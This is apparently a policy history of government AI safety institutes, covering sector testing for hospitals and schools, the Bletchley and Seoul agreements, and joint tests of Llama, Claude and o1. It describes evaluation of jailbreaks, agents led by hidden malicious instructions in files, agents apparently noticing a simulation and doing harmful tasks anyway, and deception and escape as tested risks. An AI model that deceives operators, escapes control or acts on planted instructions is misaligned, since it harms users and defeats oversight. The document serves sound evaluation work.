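Many of the requirements concern harmful content. A product must filter it throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and deliberately misspelled text, and adjust the filter to pupils' ages and needs. It must also resist prompts meant to make it break its rules. If a pupil looks for dangerous material, or types something that suggests abuse or self-harm, the product must alert a responsible adult at the school. Suppliers also have to explain what they do with pupils' data, and they may not train models on pupils' work without permission from the copyright owner, who for an essay is usually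 the pupil or a parent.

The 2026 additions deal with subtler harms. An AI tutor should encourage pupils to attempt a problem before it gives them the full answer, so that they think for themselves. It should not pose as a friend, flatter pupils or use tricks to keep them online. If it detects distress, it should direct the pupil to human help.

Suppliers must test with a realistic range of users, and test again before they release a new version or switch to a new model. The company that deals with the school must show that its product complies, even where only the model's developer could fix a fault. A small tutoring firm, for example, can add filters, write stricter instructions or choose a different model, but it cannot retrain a model that belongs to OpenAI or Google.

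The standards rely heavily on the supplier's own testing, and few schools have anyone who could check the results. Most head teachers in 2026 therefore have to trust what AI companies tell them about their systems, much as ministers did before the taskforce.

### What the institutes do in these sectors

UK AISI's founding plan allowed for such work, since the 2023 policy paper listed psychological harm, manipulation and biased output among the things the institute would test. But when the government renamed the institute in February 2025, DSIT said the institute would not focus on bias, according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Bias matters in medicine because a model may serve some groups of patients worse than others. In 2026, members of the public told Health Foundation researchers that AI should not mean worse care for any group.

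The psychological work continued in the AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience Team, which studies how people use frontier AI and advises the government on the risks. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. Healthcare and education rank lower, among the areas the team is interested in monitoring. The team wants to map where people use AI, find out who is most vulnerable and test possible remedies. Much of this is social science and requires surveys and experiments with users as well as access to a model.

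UK AISI added to this work in May 2026, when it agreed with Microsoft to develop methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and to study how conversational AI "systems interact with users in sensitive contexts" (AI Security Institute, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Neither side defined "sensitive contexts", though they presumably include conversations with people who are ill or in distress. The announcements also don't give the number of users, the products to be studied or the date of any results.

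Microsoft is a useful partner because it trains models and sells products that run on them, so it can see how people use AI after release. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. In *Advancing AI evaluation*, Microsoft promises to share what it learns and apply it to its own products, but independent researchers could check the findings only if the partners also published their methods.

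Singapore has tested hospital products more directly, although its AI Safety Institute did not lead the trials. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit created by the country's digital regulator, ran an assurance pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Changi General Hospital took part with a tool that summarises medical reports. Synapxe, the public health system's technology agency, also took part.

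The organisers drew lessons from the whole group rather than ranking the products. Participants found that the risks worth testing depended heavily on the setting, and that nobody had a suitable set of test questions ready. Checking only a product's final answers was sometimes not enough, because a fault could begin at an earlier step, such as fetching the wrong document. Participants also found that a second AI model could help mark the answers, but only if people checked its marking.

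Japan's AI Safety Institute has taken a lighter approach, bringing companies and specialists together in a healthcare working group to adapt its general AI testing guidance to health services. Like the rest of the institute's guidance, the group's work has no legal force.

### One chatbot, tested twice

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot for patients who take blood-thinning tablets at home. A supplier builds it on a frontier model, adds the hospital's leaflets and tells it to send urgent cases to a nurse. Late one evening a patient types, "took my tablet twice today by mistake, gums bleeding a bit". The patient needs urgent medical advice.

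UK AISI may have tested the underlying model before its release. Its testers would have asked whether the model could help somebody hack a network or make a biological weapon, whether users could break its safeguards, and perhaps whether it tended to deceive its operators. Some of this matters to the hospital, since an attacker might trick a chatbot into revealing other patients' records. But a model could do well on all of these tests and still tell the patient to wait until morning. A filter designed to block questions about overdoses could even do harm if it also blocked the patient's question.

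In a sector test, clinicians would first write several hundred patient messages like the one above, some of them vague, misspelt or in poor English, and agree how urgent each one is. Testers would then send each message to the finished chatbot several times, because its answers vary, and count missed emergencies separately from false alarms.

An invented example shows why both counts matter. If the chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month, 100 of them urgent, and catches 95% of the urgent ones, it misses five patients. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 conversations, nurses receive 495 false alarms along with 95 real ones. Fewer than one alert in six is genuine, so tired nurses may start to ignore the alerts, and only a trial in the hospital can show whether they do.

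Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, described research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. This suggests that recognising a problem and acting on it are separate abilities, so a test of whether the model understands the message would miss the fault. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reported that another team evaluated 810 chatbot conversations and found that the systems often amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. Such harm can build up over many messages, even if each looks acceptable alone.

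A chatbot for pupils would need a test specific to education. The supplier could check in a laboratory whether it gives away answers, but finding out whether pupils learn more with it takes a classroom trial with a comparison group.

### Should institutes do sector work?

UK AISI's own researchers argue for sector work on the grounds that the greatest risks of a new technology usually come from how people deploy it, rather than from the technology itself. If they are right, an institute that looks only at unreleased models will miss much of the danger. The institute also employs technical staff whom a hospital or school could not easily hire, and can study questions that companies have little reason to pay for.

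There is also an economic argument. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), by Cambridge University's AI programme, ai@cam, argues that much of the hoped-for innovation cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate and evaluate AI. Ministers had said much the same when they announced the taskforce.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help set requirements for firms that test AI, especially for critical national infrastructure. An accreditation body could then certify those firms, and public buyers could choose among them. They accept that this goes beyond the institute's present remit and would need a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, and think it should neither lead the public sector's adoption of AI nor become a research funder. It already funds some research, through its Challenge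 Fund and an earlier £8.5 million grants programme.

Their limit on adoption is right. Both testing and promoting AI would create a conflict of interest, and the institute lacks the clinical knowledge and legal powers to approve hospital chatbots. Its 2023 plan also ruled out declaring any system "safe", which is roughly the assurance hospitals and schools want before they buy.

The institute could still help the bodies that make these decisions. Many medical and educational products run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can appear at once in every product built on it. If UK AISI found that a new version was more likely to flatter distressed users, the MHRA and the Department for Education would want to know before suppliers switched to it. No hospital could discover this as early. Under the 2023 plan, the institute would share its findings with regulators where appropriate,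 but developers may be less forthcoming if their customers could lose a licence to sell because of a test result.

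## November 2023 to 2024: institutes founded in Britain, the United States and elsewhere

Sunak launched UK AISI on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration had announced an American institute the day before, and other countries soon followed. Few of the new bodies could get access to an unreleased model. Those that joined an international network spent much of their time together on the more basic problem of getting two governments to give the same model the same score.

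### What governments and developers agreed at Bletchley Park

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration, as Hughes reported in *UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of unusually powerful systems and named testing as one way to meet it, but did not specify who would check the developers' tests.

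On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies discussed the question. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China did not take part. According to the chair's statement, UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. They also planned to build their own testing capacity and to share results with countries where a model would be in use. In its press release, the UK Government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their models.

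No developer promised in the statement to provide a particular model, a date or a depth of access, and most of the governments' commitments were things they would "plan to" do. The statement also tied each government's role to models "developed within their countries". Of the ten companies, only Google DeepMind had its headquarters in Britain, and most of the others were American. Read literally, the statement made the United States the main tester and left Britain to rely on shared results or the companies' goodwill. But it also preserved every government's responsibility to protect its own citizens from models used in its country, which gave Britain some grounds for asking for access.

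### What Britain asked its institute to do

DSIT gave UK AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and assigned it three functions to carry out that mission.

The institute's main task was evaluation. It would test whether a model could help people commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, what harm the model might do to society, how well its safeguards withstood attack, and whether it might escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

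The institute would also do research, including on evaluation methods. DSIT worried that testers could underestimate a system, since a model that fails a test might have passed with a better prompt. Other suggested projects included secure ways to train a model further on sensitive data, and approaches to safer AI that companies had neglected.

Its third function was to exchange information, all of it shared voluntarily. Competition law and trade secrets make it hard for rival companies to tell each other about safety problems, so DSIT thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between. It might also help set up a way for academics and the public to report harms.

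"The Institute is not a regulator," DSIT wrote. The institute would not determine government regulation or take responsibility for any decision to release a model, and its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests. DSIT expected companies to act where governments identified risks, but it was still working out a process for this. The institute's work also depended on access, and DSIT said only that it would seek the access companies had promised the taskforce.

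DSIT promised to fund the institute each year until the end of the decade at the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level, provided the funding was still needed. It also gave the institute priority use of the national AI computing facility.

### The American institute and the duty to report

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The order required NIST to write guidelines for evaluating AI systems and for red-teaming them, which means attacking them to find faults. It did not create an institute, but Vice-President Kamala Harris announced one, US AISI, in London on 1 November. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST.

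Companies were used to working with NIST and already followed some of its voluntary standards, notably on computer security. In May 2024 US AISI set three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practices, and supporting the organisations that would use them. These goals put more weight on writing guidance for others than the British remit did.

A consortium that started in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups helped with the guidance. Members contributed expertise to working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and capability evaluation. Membership did not oblige a developer to give access to its models, but individual companies agreed to do so later in 2024. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, less than a tenth of the British taskforce's initial budget.

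The order's only real compulsory powers were reporting requirements, which lay outside the institute. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. These developers also had to report the results of their own red-teaming and how they protected the training run and the finished model's weights from theft. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too.

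Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. This was quick because it needed no new vote in Congress, but a later president could end the duty just as quickly. The department could demand a company's test results, but the order gave it no right to run its own tests or delay a release.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The reporting duty lapsed, along with the order's instructions to NIST. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but it never took effect. US AISI survived because the order had not created it. The Defense Production Act is still law, so another president could bring the reporting duty back.

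### The other national institutes

The later institutes borrowed the British name more than the British job.

| Institute | Main purpose | Resources | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Testing guidance for companies; coordination between ministries | About 30 staff in 2025 | Government decision |
| Singapore | Research and testing methods | Host centre set up with S$50 million in 2022 | Government designation of an existing university centre |
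| South Korea | Evaluation, research and policy advice | About 30 staff planned | Government decision; a provision in the AI Basic Act since January 2026 |
| Canada | Research, much of it through outside scientists | C$50 million over five years | Government programme |
| India | Projects shared among universities and other partners, on subjects such as bias and deepfakes | Funding from the national IndiaAI Mission | Government programme |
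| China | Exchange with foreign institutes; research by member organisations | Members' own staff | None of its own |

Only South Korea's institute has a place in an AI law, and that law leaves enforcement to the science ministry.

Only the British and American institutes were equipped in 2024 to test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, so only they gave developers good reason to work through the security and confidentiality problems of sharing a model. Guidance from Japan or Singapore mattered more to firms selling finished products, whose customers might ask whether they had followed local advice. Researchers with Canadian or Indian funding could study a released model without asking its developer. A company selling worldwide could face different questions from several institutes, and one institute would not necessarily accept another's results.

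### From Seoul to an international network

Governments and companies met again in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They made a weaker commitment on outside testing, agreeing to consider the results of external evaluations, such as tests by their home governments, "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep all these promises without giving an institute access to a model.

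On 21 May governments issued a separate statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The resulting network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union (through the European AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India did not join.

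The United States became the network's first chair, and the members chose testing foundation models and addressing the risks of synthetic content as priorities, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, a joint statement on risk assessment, and the results of a first joint test.

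### One model, three scores

For that test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose old and easy public tests to learn about the testing process rather than the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, %) |
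|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths scores came from a fault in the testing. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. The three institutes found the cause only by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of an answer, and their programs picked the final answer out of the text in different ways. A model that can solve a problem still gets a zero if the limit cuts it off in mid-calculation or the program picks out the wrong number.

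Debugging could not remove the gap in reading test scores, because it came from legitimate choices about how to prompt the model. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives. Britain and Singapore used basic instructions, while the Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining the prompt. The model scored more than nine points higher in the American test than in the British one.

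Both approaches are valid, since basic instructions are closer to what a casual user would type and careful ones come closer to showing what the model can do. But if a law had set a limit at 80%, the same model would have exceeded it in the American test and stayed below it in the British one.

The Americans also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Since the worked examples were all in English, the test itself may have caused some of that gap.

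### Ten languages

In its next exercise, in the months before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the network tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore led the exercise with Japan. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The institutes translated 699 English prompts into up to nine other languages, from French and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and speakers of each language then checked its judgments.

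On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were mostly slightly worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. In the Japanese team's breakdown, attacks on one model worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, results were worse in English than in several other languages.

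The automated judge was less reliable than those averages suggest. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Typically, the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. On 400 Japanese prompts, people found 81 of one model's answers and 30 of the other's unacceptable, but the judge accepted 40 and 19 of these. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted.

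The Japanese team thought this showed promise for a screening tool, which seems generous. False alarms are tolerable in a screening tool because somebody will check them, but nobody will check a harmful answer that the tool has let through.

Translation changed some of the questions. In one prompt, "forge" became "copy" in Malay, which made the request more innocent. Canada's reviewers, judging the Cantonese answers, noted that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because T.S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Some Telugu answers were so garbled that they could count as safe. French and English reviewers also reached different verdicts on answers with much the same content, so even a perfect translation would have left some disagreement between countries.

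A smaller strand tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, some in Japanese and Korean. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts beforehand, which avoided much of the checking that the first exercise had needed, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Agents

By July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver, it had moved on to testing agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, call these tests the network's largest exercise so far. They list participants from every member except the United States, though the hacking tests used American code.

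Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as getting a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction. In a third kind, the user's request was too vague to carry out safely. One model passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%, far below the rates for conversation in the previous exercise.

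Those figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were. Under the scoring rules, an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to work the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks broke down in execution. A low pass rate can therefore reflect inability as well as unsafe behaviour. The figures could also understate the danger, since an agent that is unable to complete a fraud today may manage it after an upgrade. A few agents showed signs of detecting that they were in a simulation, and sometimes carried out the harmful task while warning against doing it in real life. The automated judges did worse than before, with verdicts that differed from human ones on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

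UK AISI led the part on hacking and ran the tests with Australia and the European AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also describes the Office's role. The testers gave two open models ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level puzzles from a set called Cybench and 79 generally easier ones from another called InterCode. They then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results.

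The choice of puzzle set affected the results far more than any other setting. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), brought almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output lowered one model's performance but not the other's.

Two other results make it harder to rely on a single score. On about half of the InterCode puzzles, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, yet the multilingual and fraud results both came from single runs. The test environment was also faulty, with signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. As Seah and colleagues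 acknowledge, such faults may have made the models look less capable than they were, which is a more dangerous error in a safety test than overestimating them.

### A new name and the first guidance

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the network's evolving priorities. Like the new British and American names, the network's name leaves out the word "safety". It describes the joint exercises fairly well, since they had produced more knowledge about tests than about the safety of any model.

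The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points that the members agreed on in San Diego. Several address problems from the exercises. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, report uncertainty, read the transcripts for faults, and consider other languages and cultures. NIST, whose centre had hosted the meeting, said the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests.

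At Bletchley, governments planned to develop shared standards "in due course". The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and find errors. It is meant for third-party evaluators and is not binding.

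The members had also been unsure how much evaluators should publish. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold material such as test questions on weapons or methods for breaking safeguards, because publishing it could help attackers or spoil the tests. The network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

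## 2024: the first testing agreements, and how a test is run

By May 2024 UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, but most leading developers had reportedly not let it test a model before release. Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to a model in June, and in August both Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company. The institutes' technical reports show in detail how a government test works.

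### The dispute over early access

Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with UK AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model.

Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, gave a more positive account in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). He wrote that his staff had tested one unnamed frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley. Both accounts could be true, because the test needed only one cooperative developer, and talks with the others would count as engagement.

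The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024. Research Professional News reported that the committee's MPs praised the institute's staff but expressed "major concern" about its lack of access to future models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, they wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, contrary to the agreement at Bletchley. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* quoted the committee's chair, Greg Clark, describing that agreement as one in which developers "would submit new models" to the institute.

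Clark's description was firmer than the Bletchley statement, so Meta could argue that it had broken no promise. OpenAI and Anthropic had a weaker excuse, because in 2023 they had also promised Sunak early access, though only vaguely.

*Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, argued that early access would not be enough. Even cooperative developers usually let testers send questions to a model but not examine its training data. Developers could also change the model after the test and release a version that UK AISI had never seen. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the law to give UK AISI access to models and the power to block a release, and considered testing meaningful only with that power. This last claim goes too far, because a developer may fix a fault without being ordered to, and ministers can prepare for a danger they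 cannot prevent. But later changes to the model are a real problem for every test that ends before the developer has finished its work.

In June, UK AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with US AISI. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on an online forum, welcomed this but suspected that the testers had received only shallow access. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. The post's author inferred the shallow access from what Anthropic did not say, which is weak evidence.

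The British and American governments had prepared for such sharing in April. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a deal under which the institutes would test models jointly, exchange staff and share access to models. Shared access was valuable to Britain, which was home to only one of the large developers.

### The August 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release. It would also do research with the companies on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

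The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST's announcement did not define a "major" model, set a minimum testing period or require companies to wait for the results before releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign agreements until May 2026, by which time NIST had renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

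A developer that declined could still release its model, and the institute could then test only the public version, with its safeguards switched on. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order, still in force in 2024, did not change this. A developer that declined did risk bad publicity, and it lost the free help of government experts with secret knowledge of weapons and hacking. These were real reasons to cooperate, but probably not strong enough to make a developer delay a launch.

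US AISI also agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a private company that does research on model evaluation. Developers of any size could take the tests voluntarily and share the results with the institutes "if desired". This could spread testing to more companies, but a developer with an embarrassing result would have good reason to keep it private.

In Britain, ministers told the MPs that they would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A statutory footing would not by itself give the institute any power over companies.

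### Agreeing on the terms of a test

An institute first has to decide whether a model is worth testing. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI explained that it had concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It used the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide, and accepted that this could miss some dangerous systems. It also wanted to retest a model after a big change, such as a new connection to web search, or when outsiders found a better way to use it.

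The institute and the developer must then agree on what to test and how to protect the developer's unreleased product and the institute's questions. A model trained on those questions can later answer them from memory. Governments may also keep the existence of a test confidential. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, and Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary on models being tested". This confidentiality makes it hard for Parliament to learn which companies have refused.

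Giving outsiders access to a model also creates a security risk, since a thief may find it easier to steal a tester's login than to break into the developer's systems. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access to the risks they bring. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, RUSI found no standard procedures for monitoring or revoking evaluators' access, so some evaluators may keep it indefinitely.

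Testers usually reach the model through an API, which lets their software exchange text with the model while it stays on the developer's computers. Besides a version with few safeguards, they may need one with the public version's safeguards, so that they can try to break them. It also helps if the developer shares its test results and explains how it trained the model, because testers can then look for what the developer missed. Developers may worry that this information will reach competitors.

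The time available before a release has ranged from less than a week to more than 20 working days. UK AISI's answer was to work in three tiers:

- The light tier consists of automated tests. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- The standard tier takes one to two weeks and adds manual work, such as adapting the tests to the model and having experts question it. It follows if the light tier suggests a relevant jump in ability.
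- The elevated tier takes several weeks, with extensive work by experts and sometimes experiments on human volunteers. It is for large jumps or worrying findings.

The institute called this its "ideal end state" rather than its current practice. It did not yet know how often the lighter first-tier tests would miss something that the more intensive second-tier tests would have caught, and a model that wrongly passed the first tier might never reach the second.

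### Choosing the risks and the tests

In 2024 UK AISI was still working on the four areas in its founding plan, which included weapons, hacking and the strength of safeguards. It tried to start from a specific path to harm and work back to the abilities someone would need. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, for instance, the prompts should read as if a beginner wrote them. When testers must use a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, they ask specialists whether it is realistic.

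For question sets, experts write the questions and a marking guide. A second model usually marks the answers, and the institute calibrates its marking against human scores. Open questions reveal more than multiple choice, where a model can reach the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones. When US AISI removed the answer choices from 200 biology questions, o1 generally did worse, though some of its wrong answers were off by only one.

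In an agent task, the testers' program sends the model a description of the task and the tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to list files. The program carries out the action in a sealed-off environment and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches the step limit. In hacking tests the goal is often to find a "flag", a random string hidden in the target system, so a computer can mark the result without human judgement.

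UK AISI built its own testing software, Inspect, and made it free for anyone to use in spring 2024. According to UK AISI, Inspect handles prompts, tools, long exchanges with a model and the marking of answers by another model. US AISI adapted public test sets to run on it, so by the end of the year the two institutes shared much of their testing software. This lets one team inspect and rerun another's test, though it does not guarantee equal scores, as the international network was finding out at about the same time.

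Testers also need something to compare a score with. They run the same tasks on older models that have been public for months, whose effects they can partly observe. They also compare the model with people, which is harder to do well because volunteers' scores depend on whether they had internet access, how long they had and whether they were paid to try hard. The best comparison for misuse is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary tools such as a search engine. This measures what the model adds, but it takes too long to run for every risk.

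### Bringing out what the model can do

A model may score poorly because the test was set up badly, even if it has the ability being tested. Much of the work is therefore elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. Testers may rewrite the prompts, add better tools, adjust the randomness of the model's answers or give the model extra training on the subject. In the joint exercises, they first ran draft tests on practice tasks, read the transcripts and fixed the problems they found, then ran the full set. They kept the practice tasks separate because tuning the set-up on the test tasks would inflate the score.

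Testers also have to choose how many steps to allow, and a limit that is high enough for one model can be too low for the next. On 40 hacking challenges, US AISI let each model take up to 100 steps per attempt. Claude's success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point with a limit of 50, which suggested that 100 was more than enough. Two months later, o1 was still solving new challenges at step counts where the other models had levelled off.

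A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next, so the institutes gave models ten attempts at most hacking tasks. They reported Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@10, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 is more relevant to hacking, because an attacker who can tell at once whether a break-in worked can keep trying. Pass@1 matters more when someone asks how to handle a dangerous chemical, since they can't safely learn by trial and error.

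### Testing the safeguards

To test safeguards, specialists send the model clearly harmful requests and count how often it complies. They then repeat the requests using known techniques for getting round refusals, and sometimes their own. Another model does most of the marking. In the Claude test, UK AISI's staff checked at least 80 randomly chosen answers that this model had marked as compliant for each combination of model, attack and question set. They also gave the model being tested harmless science questions to see whether an attack had made it less competent, because bad advice is less useful to a criminal.

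The results apply only to the protections built into the version tested. They do not cover other steps a company may take, such as watching for suspicious accounts and banning them.

### Feedback, repair and publication

In both joint exercises, the institutes gave the developer their findings before the public release. UK AISI wrote in November 2024 that the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models", so the developer decides whether to change the model, add a filter, restrict who may use it, or release it as it is. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the purpose was to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". A careful repair would include a second test, because a change that blocks one attack may leave a similar one open or make the model refuse innocent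 requests. Neither 2024 report records a repair followed by a retest.

The institutes published their results for Claude four weeks after its release and those for o1 thirteen days after. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model, and some secrecy is reasonable there. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but did not include the results. Both institutes warned readers not to treat their findings as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release.

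### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Before the release, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. They compared it with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although they did not run every test on every model. METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, assessed the new model separately, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

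The table gives the main scores from this test and the one in December. "Best rival" means the highest score among the comparison models in the same test.

| Test | Institute | Claude (%) | Best rival (%) | o1 (%) | Best rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges, Pass@10 | US | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Hacking tasks for technical non-experts, Pass@10 | UK | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
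| Hacking tasks for apprentices, Pass@10 | UK | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving machine-learning programs, average score | US | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering, Pass@1 | UK | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| General reasoning, Pass@1 | UK | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

UK AISI used 47 hacking tasks, 32 of them private, and had experts rate their difficulty. The levels included "technical non-expert", who might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", who has one to three years' experience in the field. Claude led at both levels, but its lead of 36% to 29% on the 14 apprentice tasks was a difference of one task. No model solved any of the three tasks rated for practitioners or above. US AISI used the Cybench challenges, which the international network also used later, and Claude solved one fewer than o1-preview.

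The British testers also observed how Claude performed with help from a person. In one difficult task, Claude regularly found two of the three security holes but could not exploit the third, even with hints. This is more informative than a score of zero because it shows how much a human partner would still have to contribute.

US AISI asked Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Claude did about as well as human experts at reading data tables, and much worse on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and cloning procedures. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it slightly beat the experts when it had software for analysing them, but fell well short without it. An ordinary question-and-answer test would therefore have missed an ability available to any user with the right free software.

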